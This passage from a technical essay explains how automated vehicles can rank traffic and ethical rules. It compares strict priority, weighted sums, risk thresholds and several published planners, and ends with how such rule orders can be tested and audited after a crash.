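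Censi and colleagues deliberately leave gaps in the ranking because they think a good specification should specify little. A regulator could then fix the priorities that affect safety and leave the rest to manufacturers. Gaps also greatly reduce the work of ranking. The software in nuTonomy's cars had about 15 rules for a limited area, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, so they expect to sort the rules into about a dozen groups and rank the groups.

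### Four ways past an obstacle

In the main example, a vehicle meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. For simplicity, three of the rules take only the values 0 or 1.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
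| c: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Censi and colleagues rank the blockage rule highest and path length lowest. They put lane keeping and clearance (distance from the obstacle) in between, without ranking either above the other.

Trajectory b is longer than a, but a breaks the higher-ranked blockage rule, so b is better. Trajectories c and d are also better than a, because the blockage rule justifies crossing the line. Trajectories c and d differ only in length, so c, the shorter one, is better.

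The rulebook ranks neither trajectory b nor trajectory c above the other. Trajectory b goes too close to the obstacle, and only a better result than c on a higher-ranked rule could outweigh that. The only rule above clearance is blockage, which neither trajectory breaks. Trajectory c crosses the line, and it does no better than b on any rule ranked above that one. The rulebook rules out a and d, so the developer can choose between b and c.

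Completing the order settles the choice:

- With lane keeping above clearance, the ranking from best to worst is b, c, d, a.
- With clearance above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a.

Censi and colleagues ran both complete orders on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, measuring clearance as the car's shortfall, in metres, from the required distance. The car's path around a stationary vehicle stayed in the lane but came too close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first, and crossed the line when clearance did. If the obstacle is the half-parked van with somebody unloading it, placing an ethical tier above traffic law means putting clearance first.

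The example also depends on ranking progress highest, which D'Amato and colleagues would not allow where the law explicitly bans crossing the line. Even under such a ban, the vehicle would not choose trajectory a, because it stops too close to the obstacle. The vehicle would need a fifth trajectory that stops farther back and breaks only the blockage rule. That trajectory would be the best of the five if blockage ranked below lane keeping and clearance.

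### Changing a rulebook without undoing it

Several organisations might work on the same order over many years, so each needs to know whether its changes will disturb what the others have settled. Censi and colleagues permit three changes and prove that none of them reverses a case where one trajectory is strictly better than another:

1. **Adding a priority** between two rules that had none, as in the two completed orders for the obstacle.
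2. **Merging rules of equal rank** into one, for example by adding up their scores with positive weights. In one experiment, they merged a rule against changing lanes close to an intersection with a rule against sharp turning, and the path that the planner chose depended on the weight they gave to turning.
3. **Adding a rule at the very bottom.** It can only separate trajectories that tied on every other rule.

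An international body could therefore publish a base rulebook, and each country could fill its gaps and add local rules underneath. The proof covers only consistency, so if the base rulebook ranks two trajectories wrongly, every version built on it will also rank them wrongly.

By contrast, Censi and colleagues call adding a rule at the top "very destructive". Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions highest. One trajectory passes 90 cm from a person on the pavement and hits nothing, while another stays a metre away but clips an oncoming car. The first is clearly better. A city then adds an ethical rule above all the others, requiring vehicles to stay at least a metre from people on the pavement. The vehicle now chooses the second trajectory, hitting a car to gain ten centimetres of clearance.

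Putting the new rule just below collisions would prevent this, but it could still reverse rankings further down, such as between staying in the lane and moving away from the pavement. If the new rule were left unranked instead, two trajectories that the old rulebook ranked could become incomparable, and a later merger could reverse their order.

The order in which a builder writes the tiers therefore matters. A team that starts with ethical rules and adds traffic law underneath keeps every ranking it has already checked, whereas one that adds ethical rules on top of traffic law it has tested for years has to repeat the tests. The corrections that came out of the Motional videos could also change rankings already checked. Changing a required distance or the way a rule measures danger is not one of the three permitted changes, and a new rule about giving way at crossings is unlikely to belong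 at the bottom.

### Strict priority or weighted sums

The usual alternative to strict priority is a weighted sum of the violations. *ScenicRules* lists several benchmarks for driving software, including nuPlan and CommonRoad, that combine collisions, clearance, progress and comfort in this way. A designer can use both methods in one rulebook, with weights within a tier and strict priority between tiers. The designer still has to decide which rules belong in the same tier.

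With weights, a large enough gain on a minor rule can outweigh a loss on a major one. *ScenicRules* describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which made the ride more comfortable. A strict order with comfort at the bottom would never allow this, but a weighted sum would if the weight on the lane violation were small enough.

The weights also require a common scale. Goodall (2014) writes in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that rating the severity of each outcome is the most morally difficult part of such a calculation, because it turns deaths, injuries and property damage into comparable numbers. If the scale were dollars, for instance, a vehicle that had to hit one of two cars would hit the cheaper one.

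Weights can reproduce strict priority exactly when a trajectory either keeps or breaks each rule. *ScenicRules* describes a score in which each rule's weight is 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four fully ranked rules get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule carries a penalty of 8, while breaking all the others carries a total penalty of 7. This becomes impractical for a large rulebook. With 200 fully ranked rules, the top weight would be about 8 followed by 59 zeros. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding would erase the effect of the lower rules. Gerdes and Thornton had a similar concern about penalties that differ greatly in size.

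No fixed set of weights can enforce strict priority for every graded violation, because any weight has a break-even point, like the one-in-1,000 chance in the goal function example. If a collision that is certain to happen adds a billion penalty points and each second over the line adds one, then spending an extra second over the line to cut the collision risk by one in two billion removes only half a point and raises the total, although strict priority would require it. For any fixed list of trajectories, some weight is high enough, but the next list may need a higher one.

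*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the difference to continuity, an assumption in the theory of rational choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy continuity and three other conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single score. Suppose arriving on time is better than arriving a minute late, which is better than killing someone. Continuity means that some gamble between arriving on time and killing someone is exactly as good as arriving a minute late for certain, though the chance of killing someone may be only one in a trillion.

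Strict priority violates continuity because it treats any chance of a death, however small, as worse than arriving late. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that preferences can still be consistent if they meet the other three conditions without continuity, but representing them then requires a ranked list of scores instead of a single score. Strict priority over risks is therefore coherent, but nobody who travels by road acts on it.

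### The vehicle that stays in the driveway

Goodall makes this point with Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A driverless car that applied this law literally "may refuse to shift into gear", because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. It could not brake suddenly either, because that might give its passengers whiplash.

The same thing happens in a rulebook with collision risk at the top and progress lower down. Staying parked creates almost no collision risk, and under strict priority the complete lack of progress doesn't matter. The problem remains even if the owner decides whether to travel and the vehicle decides only how, because on the road the vehicle can nearly always reduce the risk a little by breaking some lower rule.

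An example from Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebook, shows how far this can go, although it serves a different purpose in the paper. A vehicle travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and this is more likely if the vehicle slows down, because slowing looks like an invitation to cross. The collision score is the square of the impact speed in metres per second.

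| Manoeuvre | Chance that somebody steps out | Collision score if they do | Average collision score | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going, 1 metre out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

Collisions with pedestrians rank first, lane keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. If the planner applies strict priority to the average collision score, the first comparison leaves only the last two manoeuvres, swerving and braking to a stop. Lane keeping then rules out the swerve, so the vehicle stops. It would also stop for every other group of people beside the road, so it would make little progress through a town.

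A planner that considered only the most likely future would avoid this, because it would predict that nobody steps out and would keep going. But it would also keep going if the chance of someone stepping out were 10%. Ignoring unlikely events means accepting a very high level of risk without deciding what that level should be.

Wongpiromsarn makes the limit explicit. Each rule gets a threshold, and only the risk above it counts:

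excess risk = risk − threshold, or zero if the risk is below the threshold

If the limit on collision probability is one in 1,000, the vehicle keeps going. If the limit is slightly lower, it brakes to a stop, or moves out of its lane if the lane rule's threshold allows one metre. The designer could also judge each manoeuvre by its worst possible outcome. With a threshold of 200 on the collision score, the vehicle would then slow down gently, even though a collision is ten times as likely as if it kept going.

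Wongpiromsarn rightly concludes that no trajectory is best under every choice of risk measure and threshold. Those choices therefore need the same public scrutiny as the priority order. The probabilities here are invented. A real limit would have to be far lower than one in 1,000, because a vehicle that passed 100 such groups a day at that risk would hit somebody about every ten days.

### Why ignoring small differences leads in a circle

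A designer might prefer a simpler repair, which is to let the planner treat two risks as equal if they are close enough. Suppose the planner ignores differences in collision risk of less than one in a million and then chooses the trajectory that spends less time over the line. It has three options:

| Option | Collision risk, in a million | Seconds over the line |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 0.8 | 3 |
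| Z | 1.6 | 0 |

X and Y differ by 0.8, which the planner ignores, so Y beats X because it spends three seconds less over the line. Y and Z also differ by 0.8, so Z beats Y. But X and Z differ by 1.6, which the planner does count, so X beats Z, and every option loses to one of the others.

The vehicle's choice then depends on the order in which the software compares the options. If it compares X with Y and then the winner with Z, it chooses Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it chooses X, and if it starts with X and Z, it chooses Y. A planner that makes these comparisons many times a second might switch between manoeuvres. After a crash, the manufacturer could justify any of the three by citing the comparison that manoeuvre won.

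No rulebook can produce such a circle, because each rule scores each trajectory independently of the others. Censi and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking is always consistent. A tolerance does not score trajectories independently, because whether a risk counts depends on which trajectory the planner compares it with. After the Motional test, Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring small breaches of a higher rule. This avoids circles if the software applies a threshold to each trajectory separately, but it can create them if the software ignores small differences between pairs of trajectories.

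### Bands, thresholds and slack

Sorting risks into fixed bands can remove the circle, for example by rounding each risk down to a whole number per million. X and Y are then in band 0 and Z is in band 1, so the planner drops Z and chooses Y. Each trajectory has its own number again, so the ranking is consistent.

But the edges of the bands are arbitrary. If Y's risk rose from 0.8 to 1.01 in a million, Y would move into band 1, and the vehicle would choose X and spend three more seconds over the line. If the designer moved every edge down by half a unit, X would be alone in its band, and the vehicle would choose it even though nothing on the road had changed. Risk estimates also fluctuate, so a vehicle with an option near an edge could keep switching between options.

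A threshold is a band with only an upper limit. With a threshold of one in a million, X and Y have no excess risk and Z has an excess of 0.6, so the vehicle again chooses Y. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes the choice as a series of filters. The software keeps the options with the smallest excess risk on the top rule, then filters those by the next rule, and so on through every rule. If any options meet a rule's threshold, the software keeps all of them. If none does, it keeps only the option with the lowest risk, along with any that tie with it.

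Strict priority has the same weakness in that last case. Suppose avoiding pedestrians ranks above avoiding other vehicles, as Gerdes and Thornton propose, and every option has a large risk of hitting a pedestrian. A vehicle could then choose an option that is certain to hit a car because it reduces the pedestrian's risk from 20% to 19.9999%. A designer could add more bands above the threshold, with wider ones for higher risks, but each new band adds another arbitrary cutoff.

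The threshold also has to reflect how often the vehicle applies it, because a limit that sounds strict for one manoeuvre can be lax for a fleet. Suppose a vehicle makes a new decision every three seconds and accepts a risk of exactly one in a million each time. It would have a collision about every 833 hours, or every 42,000 km at 50 km/h. Figures that Goodall gives for the United States in 2009 work out at about 257,000 km of driving for each vehicle involved in a crash, so this vehicle would crash about six times as often. A real vehicle would rarely reach the limit, since most moments on the road are far safer.

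The circle also disappears if the planner measures slack from the best available option. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this for software that learns how to act. At each priority level, the software finds the best score among the remaining options and keeps every option within a set distance of it. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates how this differs from a fixed threshold with a request to arrive "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". It also cautions that an earlier learning method guarantees the right result only with slacks that are generally too tight to express what users want.

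With a slack of one in a million, the planner compares the risk of each option with that of X, which has none. It keeps X and Y, drops Z, and chooses Y because Y spends less time over the line. Slack also works when every option is dangerous. If the safest option had a risk of 20%, the planner would still ignore a difference of one in ten million, but a planner using a threshold would not.

But suppose X becomes unavailable, perhaps because another car moves into the space it needed. Y is now the safest option. Z's risk is only 0.8 in a million higher, so the planner keeps both and chooses Z, which stays off the line altogether. Losing X, which the planner was never going to choose, has made it switch from Y to Z and accept twice the risk, even though Y and Z have not changed.

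This would make the vehicle hard to audit. An investigator who knew the risks of Y and Z would also need a full list of the other options at that moment to tell which one the vehicle should have chosen. That list can depend on trivial details, such as which trajectories the planner happened to generate. With bands or thresholds, the comparison between Y and Z depends only on those two options.

Thresholds or bands therefore seem better for risks to people because, although their cutoffs are arbitrary, a regulator can publish them and an investigator can check them. Slack suits comfort and journey time, where a switch from Y to Z would hurt nobody. Passengers would also find "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" easier to understand than a fixed number of minutes for every trip.

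## Planning a manoeuvre from ranked rules

A ranking with published thresholds determines which of two trajectories is better, but the planner still has to find a good one among countless possibilities, ideally within about a tenth of a second. Engineers have worked on this search since at least 2013, and their main difficulty has been making it fast while preserving the ranking.

### Searching a graph for the smallest violation

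Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, dealt with goals that a vehicle can reach only by breaking some of its rules, such as a rule to stay in the right-hand lane. Their planner works in three steps:

1. It samples possible states of the vehicle and connects those that the vehicle could physically drive between, which produces a graph of routes.
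2. A weighted automaton, a small program that encodes the rules, follows the routes and adds a penalty wherever one of them breaks a rule.
3. The planner picks the route that reaches the goal with the least violation, then adds more samples and searches again.

They proved that the planner's answer almost certainly approaches the best possible one as samples accumulate, but the proof doesn't guarantee how good the answer will be after a tenth of a second. They tested the planner in simulation and on an autonomous system for on-demand city transport.

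The planner must reach its goal, so in effect the goal outranks every rule. If the goal is beyond the half-parked van and the vehicle can only get there by crossing the solid line, it will cross the line. An engineer who wants the vehicle to wait has to choose a different goal.

Graph search also restricts how engineers can measure a violation. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that graph search needs costs the planner can calculate piece by piece along a route. Measuring a breach by its worst moment can make the search discard the better route. Suppose two routes meet at the same point. The first has passed somebody 30 cm too close and exceeded the speed limit for four seconds. The second has passed somebody 60 cm too close but kept to the limit. Distance ranks first, so the search keeps the first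 route and discards the second. If the only way onward passes somebody 70 cm too close, both routes would have ended with the same worst shortfall, and the second would have been better because it involved no speeding.

### Constraints and costs as a ranking

Gerdes and Thornton's 2015 design made collision avoidance a constraint and traffic law a cost. Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2017 paper on ethical considerations in vehicle control. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) places that work in the deontological tradition. It also cites Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism that it is unclear how the designers of ethical planners selected the principles or how the planners resolve conflicts.

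Part of the answer lies in which rules the engineers make constraints. A simple planner for the van might solve this problem:

minimise (a × delay) + (b × time over the line)

subject to: distance from every person ≥ required distance

The vehicle cannot give up any of the required distance to reduce delay, so the constraint has strict priority over both costs. But delay and time over the line can be traded against each other at a rate set by a and b. The engineers have therefore built two tiers, with weights inside the lower one, even if they never wrote down a ranking. If they make the line a constraint as well, it moves to the top tier, and the vehicle waits until the van leaves.

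A penalty can also become a constraint by accident. Suppose each second of delay adds one point and the planner plans six seconds ahead. The vehicle will cross the line if crossing adds four points, but never if it adds eight, because the planner counts at most six points of delay, even when the driver will be unloading for a quarter of an hour. Extending the planning period to ten seconds would reverse the decision with the same weights.

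Two tiers are not enough when the constraints themselves conflict, because the planner has no basis for choosing which one to give up.

### Relaxing the lowest rules first

Xiao and colleagues solve this by treating every rule as a constraint at first and turning it into a cost only when the planner has to relax it while the vehicle is driving.

They write each constraint as a control barrier function, which limits how fast the vehicle may use up its margin on a rule. For a pedestrian, the margin is the distance beyond what the rule requires. In the simplest form, the vehicle must satisfy this at every moment:

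rate of change of the margin + k × margin ≥ 0

If k is 1 per second, a vehicle with 2 metres to spare may close in at up to 2 m/s, and a vehicle with 0.5 metres to spare may close in at up to 0.5 m/s. The margin can shrink towards zero but not below it, provided the vehicle can brake and steer hard enough.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, the extended version of this work, adds a planner that uses only what the vehicle's sensors detect. It repeats five steps:

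1. Plan a smooth path along the middle of the lane, ignoring other road users.
2. Activate the rules that apply to whatever the sensors have detected.
3. Look for steering and braking that stay close to the path and satisfy all the active rules.
4. If there is no solution, let the lowest tier fall short, at a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. Add the next tier up, and so on, until a solution appears.
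5. Apply the result for one short time step.

The researchers simulated three streets using eight ranked rules. Distance from pedestrians ranked first and minimum speed last, with lane keeping and comfort just above minimum speed. Each street had a moving vehicle in the next lane, at least one parked vehicle and at least one pedestrian.

An offline planner that knew everyone's movements in advance found no way to keep all eight rules on any of the streets. On the first two, it broke the minimum-speed rule and drove the autonomous vehicle slowly past the parked ones, because the required distances are smaller at lower speeds. On the third, where a pedestrian had just got out of the parked vehicle, it stopped the autonomous vehicle behind the parked one.

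The online planner could see only 20 metres and stopped on the first street too. To compare the two planners, the researchers moved the parked vehicles aside on the first two streets and relaxed the lane rule by hand on the third. The table shows how badly each planner then broke the minimum-speed rule, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Street | Full knowledge in advance | 20 metres of sensing |
|---|---|---|
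| One parked vehicle, moved aside | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Two parked vehicles, moved aside | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Pedestrian beside a parked vehicle, lane rule relaxed | 0.36 | 0.60 |

On the third street, both planners broke the lane rule by almost the same amount, with scores of about 0.058. The vehicle with limited sight drove more slowly, but it did not break higher-ranked rules to make up for it.

### The van beside a double line

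The third street closely resembles the example of the van being unloaded, so the online method should handle both in the same way. In this version, which uses invented figures, the van stands beside a double solid line and the oncoming lane is clear. The autonomous vehicle must stay at least one metre from a person, plus 10 cm for every metre per second of its speed, and its minimum speed is 2.8 m/s (10 km/h). If it keeps to its lane, it passes 60 cm from the driver unloading the van.

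With the eight original rules, the planner finds a solution on its second attempt:

1. With all rules active, it finds nothing. Passing inside the lane is too close, crossing breaks the lane rule, and stopping breaks the minimum-speed rule.
2. With minimum speed relaxed, stopping is allowed, so the vehicle waits behind the van.

The researchers call such a stop undesirable and suggest adding a rule about reaching the goal, ranked above lane keeping. Under D'Amato and colleagues' conditions, however, waiting is correct if the law explicitly bans crossing. The algorithm followed the ranking it was given, so the disagreement is about how the rules should be ranked.

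With the goal rule added, the vehicle crosses:

1. With all rules active, the planner again finds nothing.
2. Relaxing minimum speed no longer helps. Stopping breaks the goal rule, and even at a crawl the vehicle needs a metre and has 60 cm.
3. With lane keeping and comfort relaxed as well, the vehicle moves over the line and passes.
4. Once it is past the van, a solution that keeps every rule exists again, and the vehicle returns to its lane.

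How far the vehicle crosses the line depends on the penalties. Suppose any move away from the driver takes the vehicle over the line, and the planner adds 10 × (metres over the line)² to (metres per second below the minimum)². The total penalty is lowest when the vehicle passes at about 2.2 m/s and is 62 cm over the line. If staying behind the line had strict priority over the minimum speed, the vehicle would drive more slowly, because at 1 m/s it would need to cross by only 50 cm. The method gives higher-ranked rules larger penalties, but it adds up the weighted penalties for the rules it has relaxed instead of applying strict priority among them.

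The offline version can depart from the order in another way. It tries relaxing the lane tier alone before relaxing it together with minimum speed, and it accepts the first solution. Here it would keep to the minimum speed and cross the line by 68 cm, even though driving more slowly would reduce the breach of the more important rule.

### One reward that keeps the ranks

Trying every combination of rules takes time. Six rules can be kept or broken in 64 ways, and each may need its own optimisation. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies*, from a team led by Nvidia researchers, avoids this by turning the ranking into a single reward. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, the reward has two parts:

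reward = points for each rule kept + average margin over all rules

The lowest rule is worth a points, the next a², then a³ and so on, where a is slightly more than 2. With three rules and a at 2.01, the rules are worth 2.01, 4.04 and 8.12 points. A trajectory that obeys only the top rule earns 8.12 points, and one that obeys only the other two earns 6.05. The margins run from −1.005 to 1.005, so their average can change the comparison by at most 2.01 points, just less than the 2.07-point gap. The researchers prove that a trajectory with a better rank always earns a higher reward.

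The planner then needs only two stages. It first builds 7,776 rough trajectories by choosing one of six combinations of acceleration and steering at each of five successive points, and picks the trajectory with the highest reward. This takes less than 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor. The planner then adjusts that trajectory's steering and acceleration in ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the reward.

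No planning cycle took longer than 0.1 seconds in the road scenarios described earlier, where the vehicle changed lanes, stopped or squeezed past depending on the space available. The researchers also tested a junction with a stop sign. The vehicle stopped for a second, then gave way if a crossing vehicle was already in the junction and went ahead if the other vehicle was still far away. The slowest cycle there took 0.133 seconds. The researchers used the same settings in all six scenarios, apart from an extra rule for the stop sign, so they did not have to retune the planner for each one.

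The proof covers which rules a trajectory keeps, but not how badly it breaks the others. Suppose two trajectories both break the collision rule and keep the same lower rules. The first has a collision margin of −0.2 and a lane margin of 0.1, and the second has −0.8 and 0.9. All else being equal, the second receives a higher reward, although it intrudes much further into the space around another vehicle. The designer chooses this tie-break and could base it on the highest broken rule instead.

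The small adjustments require a reward that changes smoothly, so the planner replaces the jump between "broken" and "kept" with a steep curve. This can also put trajectories in the wrong order. With the steepness that the researchers use in an illustration, a trajectory that keeps the top rule by a margin of only 0.01 gets 57% of that rule's points, or 4.7 out of 8.12. A trajectory that clearly breaks the top rule but comfortably keeps the other two scores higher, at about 6. A margin of 0.1 restores the correct order in this example, so engineers could build a small buffer into the important rules.

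### Asking a separate module for the rules

Some planners have the traffic rules built into their mathematics, which makes it hard for a regulator to check them or for a manufacturer to replace them at a border. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, put the British Highway Code into a separate module that a vehicle's decision-making software can consult. The exchange has three steps:

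1. The vehicle sends its context (standard driving or an emergency), what it believes about the road, and what it intends to do.
2. The module finds every rule whose conditions all appear in that message.
3. It returns the actions that those rules call for, each with the label "must" or "should".

A car with its fog lights still on after the fog has cleared, for instance, receives the instruction that it must turn them off. Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code and wrote 313 rules for the module. Some of the originals needed splitting, and others, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, did not apply. A query about a red traffic light took about a millisecond.

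They tested two simulated drivers on a simple grid of roads. One followed all the advice, and the other, which they called "morally bankrupt", followed only the instructions labelled "must". Both stopped at red lights. But the second stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right in front of oncoming traffic. A planner that put all the "should" rules in its bottom tier, below journey time, might drive similarly.

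The labels give the planner a rough ranking but do not settle every conflict, and the module does not check whether its recommended actions are compatible. Collenette and colleagues found, but did not program, an implicit hierarchy in the Code: police officers directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. If an officer waved the vehicle through a red light, the module could return two contradictory instructions, and the vehicle would have to determine which takes priority.

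They expect an ethical reasoning system to be able to use the module's advice and set a rule aside when something more important is at stake. The Italian car would need such a system because the module can identify which rules apply to the emergency lane but does not decide whether to swerve.

### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Engineers still commonly solve a ranked problem one rule at a time, according to Halder and colleagues. The planner finds the best achievable result on the top rule, fixes that result as a constraint, and moves to the next rule. This method preserves the strict ranking, but each added rule adds another problem to solve.

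Their 2026 planner combines all the rules into one number instead. It sorts each violation into a limited number of levels, then writes the levels side by side in binary, with the most important rule first. Suppose there are three rules with 16 levels each. A trajectory with no collision, a lane violation of 3 and a comfort violation of 15 scores 0 × 256 + 3 × 16 + 15 = 63. One with no collision, a lane violation of 4 and no comfort violation scores 64. The planner prefers the first because its score is lower, which is also the choice strict priority requires. It can find the lowest score with an ordinary optimiser.

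One drawback is that the levels are bands, with the arbitrary edges described in the previous section. Another is that an ordinary 64-bit number can hold only 16 rules at 16 levels each. That is enough for the 14 rules in the Motional rulebook but not for the 200 that Censi and colleagues expected for a whole jurisdiction, unless the engineers grouped the rules or used longer numbers.

Halder and colleagues write their rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that involve time. In their example, a car has to get around a broken-down vehicle. The best of five trajectories crosses into the next lane, passes the vehicle and eventually returns. Two others get just as far but rank lower because they never return. A rule can therefore require a manoeuvre to end without specifying when.

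Machine learning can produce trajectories quickly, but Halder and colleagues note that learned methods typically lack formal guarantees. One response is to let a learned planner propose trajectories and use ranked rules to evaluate them. Wongpiromsarn designed the risk-aware rulebook for trajectories from either rule-based or machine-learning planners, so developers don't have to rebuild the planner around the rules. A planner based on a language model could work the same way if it produced complete trajectories quickly enough. But the rulebook can only choose among the proposed trajectories, so even if the ranking permits crossing the line, the vehicle won't do so unless the learned planner proposes it.

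Suryana and colleagues also propose a separate layer that evaluates a planner's trajectories, but it uses the reasons of the people affected instead of tiers. They modelled a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, on an empty two-lane road where a double yellow line bans overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and does not want a car following for long. The score of each trajectory is:

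score = balance × (weight × satisfaction, added up over the three people)

Each person's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over the whole trajectory. The balance factor depends on how evenly the designer spreads the weights, and it is zero if anybody's weight is zero.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Giving the cyclist much more weight favoured the widest gap, and giving the policymaker much more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes changed which manoeuvre scored highest.

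Oddly, the method favours the closest pass even though it is meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. The constants may explain this. Beyond certain thresholds, losing a metre of space and being followed for another second each multiply the cyclist's satisfaction by about 0.82, so they count equally, and a close pass lasts only a few seconds. The cited studies support the idea that cyclists dislike being followed, but they do not establish that a second of it is as bad as losing a metre of space.

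The balance factor does not protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same amount and cannot change which one scores highest, except by reducing them all to zero. Suryana and colleagues present the method as a way of making such conflicts visible, which it does well, and do not claim that the car should overtake illegally. A planner that had to keep a minimum distance would need to treat it as a constraint before adding up each party's satisfaction.

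### Too little time, wrong predictions and missing rules

The online planner in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* took about 0.9 seconds per step on a desktop computer. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 12.5 metres in that time, so it would reach a pedestrian 12 metres ahead before the first calculation finished. The researchers used general-purpose software and expected a better solver to be much faster. The planner with a single reward took about 0.1 seconds, in which the vehicle would travel 1.4 metres at the same speed, but it ran on a powerful desktop graphics processor.

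Relaxing rules from the bottom up also takes longest in the worst emergencies. The planner succeeds on its second attempt if only the lowest rule prevents a solution, but if the top rules conflict, it must first try relaxing every lower tier, and it has no trajectory until an attempt succeeds. A vehicle that uses this method needs a default response, such as braking, that it can start immediately. A planner that compares ready-made trajectories can instead, at any point, use the best one it has found so far.

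Faster calculation does not help if the prediction is wrong. The online planner assumes that other road users will keep accelerating and steering as they are now, and the single-reward planner was given their future movements. Suppose an oncoming car at 50 km/h starts to accelerate at 2 m/s². After three seconds it is nine metres closer than predicted. Both planners recalculate after every step, so they would detect the change, but by then the vehicle may be beside the van with no room to pull back in.

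One way to allow for such errors is to judge a trajectory by its bad outcomes. Wongpiromsarn lets the designer choose a risk measure for each rule. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 5% chance of a collision with a violation score of 200, and otherwise scores zero. "Value at risk" at the 90% level is the score that the vehicle will stay at or below in 90% of cases. Here that is zero, so the collision doesn't affect it. "Conditional value at risk" averages the worst 10% of cases and gives 100. Neither measure corrects the prediction if the real chance of a collision is 20% rather than 5%.

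Rules can also be missing. The rules for the three simulated streets did not include one about reaching the goal, so the vehicle waited behind a parked car. Other rules are in the software but may not take effect. The Highway Code module can apply a rule about a temporary sign only if the vehicle reports the sign, and it cannot detect that a report is incomplete.

The same problem can affect the top tier. The online planner removes its pedestrian rule from the ranking unless the sensors detect a pedestrian. If they miss a person beside the van, the planner may find a trajectory that satisfies all the remaining rules. The van would then pass within a few centimetres of the person, or hit them, with a violation score of zero.

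## Testing the order and auditing it after a crash

After such a crash, the vehicle's scores would show that it had broken no rule. To find the fault, an investigator must compare three things that Glavaničová and Pascucci distinguish: the rules the vehicle was supposed to follow, the rules its software contains, and what the vehicle did. If the sensors miss a person beside the van, the intended and programmed rules may still match. If the Italian car stays out of the emergency lane, it may be doing what its software requires, in which case the fault is in how somebody wrote or programmed the rules.

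Glavaničová and Pascucci borrow two terms from logic, correctness and completeness, and apply both to the rules and to their priority order.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules | Following the program never makes the vehicle break an intended rule | The program allows 50 km/h on a street with a limit of 30 km/h |
| Complete rules | The program enables the vehicle to follow the intended rules in every situation they cover | Drivers must obey a police officer's hand signals, but the program has no instruction about them |
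| Correct order | The program adds no priority to the intended order | The program ranks keeping traffic moving above giving cyclists room, and the intended order does not |
| Complete order | The program leaves out no intended priority | The program contains the duty to avoid the pedestrian and the ban on the emergency lane, but ranks neither above the other |

A program can be stricter than the law and still be correct. For example, a vehicle programmed to stay below 100 km/h never breaks a 120 km/h limit. But a program that reverses a priority fails both tests of the order, because it adds a wrong priority and leaves out the right one.

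In Censi and colleagues' rulebook, a manufacturer may add a priority between two rules that a regulator left unranked. Under Glavaničová and Pascucci's test for a correct order, that addition is an error. An auditor can't tell a permitted addition from a mistake unless the published order marks which unranked pairs manufacturers may rank.

Glavaničová and Pascucci doubt that anyone will ever write complete rules for all traffic. They suggest starting with one category of vehicle, one category of street and a few kinds of road user, and adding others once the results are good enough.

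### Two teams and two Nevada traffic rules

These comparisons assume that the intended rules are clear, which an experiment published in 2022 gives reason to doubt. Teams at Motional and Kontrol, a company whose software checks whether vehicles obey traffic law, separately wrote formal versions of two Nevada traffic rules. The rule on yielding at intersections depends heavily on judgement. The rule on turn signals looks much more exact. It requires drivers to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet before turning in a business or residential district, and at least the last 300 feet elsewhere.

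The teams used similar mathematics but read the rules differently. Motional tried to capture the purpose of each rule as well as its wording, which made its versions broader and more restrictive. Kontrol kept to the wording and assumed that other laws covered any gaps. For example, the turn signal rule sets no maximum distance, but Motional added one from other sources. A vehicle that signalled a mile before its turn could therefore break Motional's version of the rule and satisfy Kontrol's.

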